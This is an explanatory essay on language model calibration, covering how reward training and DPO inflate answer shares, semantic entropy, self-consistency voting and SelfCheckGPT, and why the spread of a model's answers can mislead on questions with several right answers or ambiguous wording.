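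The argument may also explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident even though they are trained on the same kind of loss as language models. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of classifiers often keep training after the loss on new data has begun to rise, because they care about the number of errors rather than the loss. Developers of language models usually stop earlier.

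### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five examples showing the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for the maths problems, after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought).

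Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they wrote one word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. These small models get many more questions wrong, so to be calibrated they must spread their answers more widely.

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. To see how different kinds of post-training affect calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral-7B with two post-trained versions. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on example conversations. The other had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory,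 since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

Chain of thought also made base models underconfident, at least in maths, though they were calibrated when they had to answer immediately. On GSM8K, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of reasoning correctly through each problem, and its mistakes lead to many different wrong numbers. The correct number will then be the most common answer on nearly every problem. The most common answer will therefore have a share of about 60% but be right almost 100% of the time. The other 40% measures how often the reasoning goes wrong, not doubt about the final answer. Someone who read the 60% share as a credence of 0.6 would badly underestimate how reliable the most common answer is.

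Their theory allows for this, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. To test the idea more directly, they trained a small set of extra weights to predict a model's own final answers from the question alone, using five sizes of one base model and three answer styles. Calibration was good where the predictions were close to the model's answer distribution. This supports the theory only modestly, because there were just 15 cases, all on GSM8K, and the ones with poor predictions were the chain-of-thought cases and the smallest model. The result may mostly reflect the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

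Base models may also be poorly calibrated on long texts that involve no reasoning. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) discusses evidence that the spread of a model's next-token probabilities matches its loss early in a text but becomes too large as the text grows, because errors accumulate. For short answers, *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that averaging over several wordings of a question did little to improve the calibration of the base version of Llama 2, which suggests that the model was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat version was more sensitive to wording.

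### Why rewards break the match

Researchers have long known that post-training can harm calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and training on human feedback make them less calibrated, even when accuracy improves.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how this can happen. In this kind of training, a model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

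E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution π has moved from the old one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of what the best distribution looks like. It sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β[ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

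π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose that a base model is perfectly calibrated on a set of yes/no questions. It says "yes" to each of them 60% of the time, "yes" is right for 60% of them, and the model can't tell which ones. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, then "yes" has an expected reward of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4. With β at 0.1, the odds of "yes" rise from 1.5 to

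1.5 × exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.1) = 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1

The share of "yes" answers is now about 92%, although "yes" is still right for only 60% of the questions. The change does raise the accuracy of a sampled answer, from 52% to about 58%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Original share, equal to accuracy | Share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 77% | 90% |
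| 60% | 65% | 92% | 99% |
| 80% | 88% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As β approaches zero, the model says "yes" every time, so rewarding correct answers recreates the situation behind the forced-choice objection.

The effect in these examples is close to that of lowering the temperature. At β = 0.1, it is almost the same as sampling the original model at a temperature of one-sixth. This may be why raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). A 92% share could therefore, in principle, be converted back to 60%, but only if the sample contains enough dissenting answers to count. If training has raised a share from 80% to 99.9%, a sample of 100 answers will usually contain none.

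Real training rarely reaches this ideal distribution, but it pushes the model in the same direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not change. A model can lose correct answers this way as well as wrong ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a question has several correct answers and β is small, training can concentrate the model on fewer and fewer of them. A high share for one answer would then not be evidence that the others are wrong.

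DPO has a similar effect for a different reason. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* that the DPO loss depends only on how much the probabilities of the better and worse replies have changed relative to each other. Widening this gap always lowers the loss, so nothing in DPO keeps the absolute probabilities calibrated.

They also tested whether calibration can return, using Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They measured confidence from token probabilities. For open-ended tasks, they used the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct. Further supervised fine-tuning reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034. In the models they tested, confidence tended to stay near zero where accuracy was low and jump to nearly one once accuracy passed some threshold, which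 is roughly how a good guesser would behave.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the gap to about 7% on a set of common-sense questions. Models trained with a popular form of reinforcement learning were about 3% more accurate but still extremely overconfident.

Developers could also train for calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that makes agreement between sampled answers track correctness. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, instead train a model to list several answers in one reply with a confidence for each, so that its uncertainty appears there rather than across repeated samples. For a patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood, their model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and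 bronchitis 0.30.

### Tests on chat and reasoning models

An early test on commercial models doesn't fit this account neatly. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. For every model, answers with higher shares were more often correct. But o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, was the best calibrated, with shares that roughly equalled its accuracy.

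Wei and colleagues' choice of questions may have helped o1-preview in the comparison. They kept a question only if at least one of four sample answers was wrong, and most of those samples came from GPT-4 models. This would make GPT-4o look more overconfident than it would on ordinary questions. Two distortions may also have partly cancelled out in o1-preview. Training on rewards tends to raise the share of the most common answer, while sampling a new chain of reasoning each time tends to lower it. If so, the match between share and accuracy would not mean that the share was a credence.

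*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also found mixed effects. It sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In one model trained only with reinforcement learning, the gap rose by 0.042 to 0.156. Another model, trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, had a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.146 for its base model. The paper also reports that supervised fine-tuning alone, which trains a model on example text, made calibration worse. That result is less surprising if the examples teach a model to reason before it answers.

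A model's answer share can be much higher than its accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Fifty-three people on a graduate course had collected the samples, drawing 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the largest model's most common answer had an average share of 89% but was right 48% of the time. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the agreed answer was still wrong 48% of the time. At the same level of agreement, the middle-sized model, GPT-4.1 mini, was wrong 36% of the time. Any errors in the benchmark's answer key would inflate these error rates, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

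When GPT-4.1 mini used chain of thought, its average answer share hardly changed, but its accuracy rose from 52% to 58%. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, the error rate fell from 39% to 28%. Chain of thought can therefore improve the calibration of an overconfident model, even though it harms that of a base model.

Ding also ran a small test on three Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average share of 94% but was right only 58% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time, and its shares better predicted which answers were correct. The difference in accuracy between the two models is only two or three questions, and Ding could not control the temperature or stop the models from reasoning first. But Opus's gap of 36 percentage points between share and accuracy is hard to attribute to chance. Near-unanimous answers from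 a model like this are weak evidence of correctness, at least on questions this hard.

### Could a model be calibrated without having credences?

The shares may not be credences even if Nakkiran and colleagues are right about base models. Hofweber and colleagues pointed out that a base model is judged by how well it predicts text, and that its predictions match the truth only where the writers are reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues accept this. They describe calibration as one way to measure how closely a model's distribution matches that of its training text, and they would expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

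If the writers are calibrated as a group, an answer given by 60% of them is right 60% of the time. A model that fitted the mixture reading would then be calibrated too, because it would reproduce their answers in the same proportions, and this wouldn't require it to have any belief of its own about where Reicha died.

An even simpler program could pass the test. If 60% of the composers in a quiz died in Paris, a program could ignore their names and say "yes" to every question with probability 0.6. Its most common answer would be right 60% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would contain no information about Reicha in particular. A person who knew only the overall figure should also have a credence of 0.6 about each composer, but we would attribute that credence to her because of how she would reason and bet, and the program doesn't reason or bet.

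Base models do better than this program because their confidence varies between questions and their accuracy varies with it, so they must carry some information about which of their answers are likely to be right. Someone who thinks that models have credences could say that having a degree of confidence is just having this information. A sceptic could reply that the information is only about how predictable the writers are. On most trivia questions, written answers are nearly always correct, so the two kinds of information coincide and calibration can't show which kind a model has.

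Poor calibration doesn't show that a model lacks credences either. Many people are overconfident, and we usually conclude that their credences are too high, not that they have none. A model that says "yes" 92% of the time when "yes" is right 60% of the time might have a credence of 0.92 that is too high. Or it might have a credence of 0.6, and training might have taught it to favor the more likely answer, as a good guesser would.

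## What do semantic entropy and self-consistency measure?

Many developers use the spread of a model's answers without asking whether the share of samples that give an answer is the model's credence in it. They usually just want a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong. If a model answers a medical question ten times and names the same drug each time, they trust it more than if it names four different drugs.

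Semantic entropy turns this spread into a single number. If the possible answers have probabilities p_i, their entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and ten equally likely answers have an entropy of 2.30 nats.

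Unlike the share of the most common answer, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. If a model asked where Reicha died answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "Vienna" 40% of the time, the entropy is 0.67. If it answers "Paris" 60% of the time and names four other cities 10% of the time each, the entropy is 1.23.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Ordinary entropy counts each wording of an answer as a separate outcome. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these three texts is 0.94, the same as it would be if the second answer were "Rome". But the first two answers mean the same thing, so their probabilities can be added. This gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and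 the entropy falls to 0.33.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answer distribution after grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) later refined the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, with truncation that includes a top-p threshold of 0.9. This truncation can hide a rare answer completely. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.92 and "no" 0.08, every sample will be "yes".

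Next they group the answers by two-way entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Reicha died in Paris" and "Paris is where Reicha died" entail each other, so they belong to the same semantic class. "Reicha died in Paris" also entails "Reicha died in France", but not the other way round, so those two go into separate classes even though both are true. The comparison has to include the question, because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own.

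A second language model makes these judgements. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing class and starts a new class if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to detect entailment. They checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given text.

The probability of a class c for a prompt x, written P(c | x), is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in c.

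The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer always looks improbable. To correct for this, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens instead of adding it up. They say that this has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. They then rescale the class probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculate the entropy:

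SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

(The estimate in the 2023 paper was different. As printed, it gives every class equal weight, which would produce 1.20 in the Paris and London example instead of 0.33.)

Token probabilities are unavailable for some commercial models. For these, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version of semantic entropy, which sets P(c | x) to the answer share, the fraction of samples in class c. It works about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

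Suppose a model answers "Did Anton Reicha die in Paris?" in ten full sentences, no two of them alike. If we count each sentence as a separate outcome, the entropy is ln 10 whatever the sentences mean. The semantic entropy depends on how many of them mean "yes":

| "Yes" / "no" | Entropy of the ten sentences | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 9 / 1 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 8 / 2 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
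| 6 / 4 | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| 5 / 5 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

If one answer in ten differs from the rest, semantic entropy is almost half its maximum for two classes, and at a 6/4 split it is 97% of the maximum. So the measure separates unanimous answers from divided ones well, but barely separates a 60/40 split from an even one. It is 0.67 whether the model says "yes" six times and "no" four times or the reverse. A credence concerns one particular proposition, whereas semantic entropy measures how divided the answers are, regardless of which one the model favours.

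The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The entailment test put these in different classes, so the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

### How well it predicts errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on four base models from the OPT family, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions that the largest model got wrong, ten samples contained 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 on questions it got right. On questions about a given text, the averages were 1.77 for wrong answers and 1.27 for right ones.

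Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test on six chat models from 2023: three sizes of LLaMA 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. They used 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic. They removed the passages that came with some questions because the models made too few mistakes with the passages available. For each question, they sampled ten answers to measure the entropy and graded an eleventh, sampled at a temperature of 0.1.

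Each method's score was its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Showing the model its own answers and asking whether the main one was true averaged 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states averaged 0.687.

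So semantic entropy contains real information about which answers are wrong. But this doesn't show that answer shares are credences, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the answers. Doubling every entropy, or squaring it, would leave the score unchanged. The most useful temperature need not be the one at which shares match credences either. Kuhn and colleagues got their best trivia results at 0.5, which makes a model's answers more lopsided than they are at temperature 1. (Farquhar and colleagues found that the details of sampling made little difference.)

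Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may say KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on another. The researchers could tell from the ten answers together that the model was unreliable on a question, but each answer came from a separate run that had no access to the other nine. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support their suggestion that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued.

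### The error from small samples

Ten samples are often too few to measure entropy accurately. If a model says "yes" 95% of the time, the true entropy is 0.20, but there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten samples are "yes" and the estimate is 0. If the true split is 60/40, both answers will almost certainly appear, but the estimate is still too low on average (0.62 instead of 0.67), because samples more uneven than 60/40 lower it by more than samples closer to even raise it.

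The error is larger when there are many rare answers. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) describes a simulation with 1,000 possible outcomes, of which only 141 appeared in the sample. The other 859 had a combined probability of less than 5%, yet leaving them out caused most of the underestimate.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for this problem in five instruction-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy was unknown, so they used an estimate from 100 samples in its place. The discrete estimate from ten samples was too low on average. It was least accurate on biomedical questions, where its mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models.

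One remedy for answer classes missing from the sample is borrowed from ecology, where researchers have to estimate how many species they haven't caught yet. If f₁ is the number of classes that appear exactly once among n samples, then f₁/n is an estimate of the chance that the next sample will belong to a new class. Suppose ten answers name Paris six times, Vienna twice, and Prague and Leipzig once each. Two cities appear exactly once, so there is roughly a 20% chance that an eleventh answer would name a new city.

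An established formula, the Chao–Shen estimator, uses this figure to correct the entropy. With C = 1 − f₁/n and p̂_i for the share of class i, it is

H = −Σ C p̂_i ln(C p̂_i) / [1 − (1 − C p̂_i)^n]

Multiplying by C shrinks the observed shares to leave some probability for unseen answers. The denominator is the chance that a class of that size would appear in the sample at least once. Dividing by it gives rare classes more weight, to make up for similar ones that didn't appear. In the example with four cities, the correction raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42.

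McCabe and colleagues combine this formula with a second estimate of the number of classes, based on how strongly the answers entail each other. On the biomedical questions, the combined estimate reduced the mean squared error to between 0.69 and 0.83.

No correction can solve the problem completely. The Chao–Shen formula doesn't work if all ten answers are different, since C is then 0, and it changes nothing if they are all the same. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general. Mistakes in grouping can also make the estimate too high, because a classifier that splits one meaning into several makes the answers look more varied than they are. These difficulties matter less for a one-word "yes" or "no", because there are only two classes and a researcher with access to the token probabilities doesn't need to sample.

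### Comparisons on newer models

A more accurate entropy estimate is only slightly better at predicting errors. McCabe and Huang compared many methods on six datasets and five open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, including Phi-4 and Granite 4.0. Several corrected estimates of entropy ranked above standard semantic entropy, but five of them had AUROC scores within about 0.0006 of each other.

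The best method in that comparison estimates how many separate meanings the answers have, rather than their entropy. It treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between answers that entail each other. In the earlier study, McCabe and colleagues had also found that estimates of the number of meanings predicted errors at least as well as most more complex methods. If the number of meanings predicts errors as well as their probabilities do, then much of the predictive value comes from whether the model gives several different answers, regardless of how often it gives each one.

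Semantic entropy also tends to be higher on questions that other models find hard. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of two collections of competition maths and defined a problem's difficulty for one model as the fraction of seven other models that got it wrong. Semantic entropy had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with difficulty on both collections. The correlation for the average entropy of individual tokens was only about 0.25, though that figure covered more models.

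The correlation was only a little weaker (0.48 and 0.40) among problems that the measured model got right. So a model's answers varied more on problems that were hard for other models, even when its own final answer was correct. Uncertainty would produce this pattern, but so would making more slips in longer calculations. Bao and colleagues say that signals of this kind need not directly measure a single internal belief.

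An experiment on very small models shows why the source of the samples matters. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models with about one billion parameters or fewer, using 20 to 50 questions from each dataset. The average token entropy was almost zero in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets. Yet when one of these models answered a multiple-choice question five times, its answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats (1.92 bits).

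Mudgal concludes that small models can be certain of each token but uncertain of the answer. This can happen in longer texts, where an early token determines the answer. But Mudgal reports very short answers in which each token had a probability above 0.999. Five samples from such a distribution would almost never differ, so the token probabilities and the five answers probably came from different prompts or settings.

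### Self-consistency and majority votes

Self-consistency uses repeated answers both to choose an answer and to measure confidence in it. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, which prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several different chains of reasoning, and takes the most common final answer. Self-consistency improved on greedy decoding for all four models in the study.

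Voting helps because a greedy choice of tokens doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model can begin a problem in three ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and leads to the answer 17. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each, and both lead to 18. Greedy decoding takes the first route and answers 17, although 60% of sampled chains end in 18. When a model answers in one word without reasoning first, there are no separate routes to combine, so a vote with enough samples gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

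One way to understand the vote is to treat each sample as a noisy measurement of the right answer. If each sample is right with probability q, and there are only two possible answers, the chance that a majority of n samples is right (for odd n) is

Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) q^k (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With q = 0.6, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

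But the same formula applies when the more common answer is wrong. Suppose that a model says "yes" 60% of the time:

| Number of samples | Vote is right if "yes" is right | Vote is right if "yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With more samples, we can be more certain which answer the model gives most often. Whether that answer is true depends on the model's training, not on the number of samples.

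For the same reason, we can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether voting will help. Suppose a model's individual answers to a set of yes/no questions are right 60% of the time overall. If the chance of a right answer is the same for every question, 101 votes raise the accuracy to 98%. If it is instead 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, the average is still 60%, but voting makes the model almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second. Accuracy then falls to about 54% with 11 votes and 50% with 101.

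On a different reading, the share of the vote is the model's credence. If "yes" gets 61 of 101 votes, the model is about 60% confident, and a larger sample would only measure that confidence more precisely. The two readings can lead to very different conclusions from the same votes. Suppose we start at even odds and treat each vote as an independent measurement that is right 60% of the time. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. With 61 votes against 40, the odds are 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1.

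For a one-word answer about where Reicha died, the figure of 5,000 to 1 would be absurd. All 101 samples come from the same probabilities and differ only in the random number that picks the word. After the first few samples, we keep learning about the model but learn nothing more about where Reicha died, even though the votes are independent of each other.

When a model reasons before answering, it can make more sense to treat the samples as measurements. Each chain is a new attempt at the calculation, and if the failed attempts reach different answers, the right answer stands out as the most common. The results of Nakkiran and colleagues fit both readings. When base models answered directly, the share of samples that gave an answer matched the models' accuracy, but when they reasoned through maths problems, the share understated it.

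So the meaning of a 60% vote depends on the kind of task. A developer can check which interpretation fits by measuring how often answers with a 60% share are correct on questions with known answers.

### Checking a passage against other samples

Voting works best when a response contains a single answer. A biography of Reicha might contain 20 claims, some true and some invented. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) extends the comparison of samples to longer texts like this. The method takes one response, generates several more from the same prompt, and checks how well they support each sentence of the first. If one biography says Reicha died in Prague and the others name other cities, the sentence gets a high inconsistency score, which the method treats as a sign that the model made it up.

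*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several ways to measure the support, including comparing short sequences of words, comparing answers to questions about the text, testing for entailment, and asking a language model to judge. *SelfCheckGPT* reports that asking a language model was clearly the best method but needs a lot of computing power. Its experiments used 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, and scored whole sentences, although a sentence can contain both true and false claims.

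*SelfCheck-Eval*, a later method, includes a simpler check that measures how often each word, or a word with a similar meaning, occurs across all the responses. The check is based on the assumption that invented material will be rare, as "Prague" would be if only one biography mentioned it.

Whole passages are harder to compare because they can differ without disagreeing. One biography may describe Reicha's family and another his teaching, and a true but obscure detail may appear in only one. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by splitting a passage into separate claims and having a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then ask the original model each question three times and calculate the semantic entropy of its answers together with the claim. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better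 than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

### Disagreement, ignorance and contradiction

All these methods rely on a link between how much a model has learned and how much its answers vary. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT assume a model that has learned the answer will keep giving it, while one that hasn't will tend to make up a different answer each time. Self-consistency assumes wrong answers are scattered enough for the right one to be the most common.

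A model can repeat the same mistake in every sample, and Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024) that semantic entropy doesn't detect such mistakes. An ambiguous question can also produce varied answers even when the model knows a great deal. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that semantic entropy and five other measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. McCabe and colleagues say that such measures are better understood as indicators of semantic diversity than of factual error.

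Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Farquhar and colleagues say that the errors they detect come from a lack of knowledge, which would make the uncertainty epistemic, but they don't try to separate it from aleatoric uncertainty, which more knowledge wouldn't remove. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and so do McCabe and Huang.

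The disagreement comes from a standard formula for dividing up uncertainty. It imagines many models that would all be reasonable given the same training data, and pools their answers:

total entropy = average entropy within each model + mutual information

The first term on the right counts as aleatoric. The second measures how much the models' answer distributions differ, and counts as epistemic. Suppose one of two models always gives Paris as the place where Reicha died, and the other always gives Vienna. Each has an entropy of 0, but their pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69, all of it epistemic. If both models instead split their answers evenly between the two cities, the total is still 0.69, but all of it is aleatoric.

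Semantic entropy is computed from a single model, so it can only contribute to the first term in this formula. But the label "aleatoric" is misleading for the Reicha question, which has only one right answer. If the model learned where he died, its answers would stop varying, so the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge in the ordinary sense. The formula does show that sampling one model doesn't measure how easily slightly different training could have produced another answer.

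None of these methods requires the model to hold contradictory beliefs. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it. Other papers describe a single uncertain state. The calculations are the same under both interpretations because they use only the answer distribution. If a model says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, its semantic entropy is 0.67 nats whether it has a credence of 0.6, imitates a mixture of confident authors, or guesses with a bias towards "yes".

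A model with contradictory beliefs might show no spread in its answers to any one question. Suppose it always says "yes" when asked whether Reicha died in Paris, and always says "yes" when asked whether he died somewhere else. The semantic entropy is 0 for both questions, and a vote on either would be unanimous.

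## When do the spread and the agreement of answers mislead?

How much a model's answers vary can be a misleading sign of how much it knows. A model that knows several right answers may give a different one each time, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample.

### Questions with several right answers

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) includes the test question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. If a model gives each answer a third of the time, its semantic entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A 60/40 split about where Reicha died has an entropy of 0.67 nats. A developer who ranked the two questions by entropy would therefore trust the model less on the fire triangle question, even though all its answers to that question are correct.

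Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice in *Why Don't You Know?*. They started from questions with several right answers, such as one asking for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. They wrote a second version of each question with enough detail to leave only one right answer, and a third that was too vague to answer without asking what it meant. They put the resulting 539 sets of three questions to five models, including GPT-4.1.

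They scored 16 measures of uncertainty by discarding the answers each measure rated least certain and checking how much the accuracy of the rest improved. A score of 0 means the measure did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it ranked the answers perfectly. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. All the other measures also scored lower on questions with several right answers. Asking the model how confident it was had the largest drop, from 0.611 to 0.262, though this still worked fairly well for GPT-4.1.

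Tomov and colleagues argue that no measure based only on the answer distribution can avoid this problem. They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the true distribution of right answers, p*, and the model's own distribution, p:

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ_i p*_i ln(p*_i / p_i)

Suppose a model splits its answers 60/40. If the 60% answer is the only right one, the distance is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. If the 40% answer is the only right one, the distance is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If both answers are right and the true distribution is also 60/40, the distance is 0. The model's distribution is the same in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them using that distribution alone.

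To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated a "true" distribution for questions with several answers by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They then compared pairs of questions to see how often semantic entropy was higher for the one where the model was further from the truth. On trivia questions with one right answer, semantic entropy ranked 73% to 91% of pairs correctly, depending on the model. On their two sets of questions with several answers, it ranked 52% to 59% and 57% to 67% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%.

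This definition of ignorance is questionable because it can count a preference for one right answer over another as ignorance, and post-training often produces such preferences. A model that says "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33% of the time has a distance of 0, while one that says "Elsa" 99% of the time has a distance of 0.89, though neither ever gives a wrong answer. But Goloburda and colleagues accepted any right answer and still found a clear decline, so the problem doesn't depend on this definition.

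### Ambiguous questions

"Yes" and "no" can both be right answers to a question that has more than one meaning. South Africa's parliament sits in Cape Town and its executive government is in Pretoria. Suppose someone asks a model "Is Cape Town the capital of South Africa?" and it says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. It may know exactly which institution is in which city but interpret "capital" differently from one answer to the next. The two answers would then be about different propositions, so they wouldn't contradict each other, and the 60% wouldn't be a credence in either proposition.

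Conflicting evidence can have a similar effect. A dataset used by Staliūnaitė and colleagues includes the question "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" and accepts both "yes" and "no".

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) gives the example of "What is a date?" A model might describe a fruit in four answers out of ten, a calendar day in three and a romantic meeting in three. The semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, but every answer is reasonable. Ilia and Aziz propose measuring the share of adequate answers instead, which is 100% here. A second model that gave ten different nonsensical answers would have higher entropy, but its share of adequate answers would be 0%.

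In a comparison on older models from the OPT family, with ten samples per prompt, the share of adequate answers predicted errors better than semantic entropy did, on both ambiguous and unambiguous prompts. Measuring that share requires a judge to decide which answers are adequate, and another language model did most of the judging. When a question comes with a passage of text, the judge can check the answer against the passage. For general knowledge questions, it has to rely on what it learned in training, so it may approve a false answer if it learned the same falsehood.

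Ambiguity doesn't always make answers vary. Goloburda and colleagues found that models almost never asked what a vague question meant. They usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently, and these answers scored as more certain than ordinary wrong answers on the uncertainty measures. The researchers counted every reply except a request for clarification as an error, so some of these "errors" may have been right under a reasonable interpretation. But the confident answers didn't indicate that the question had other meanings.

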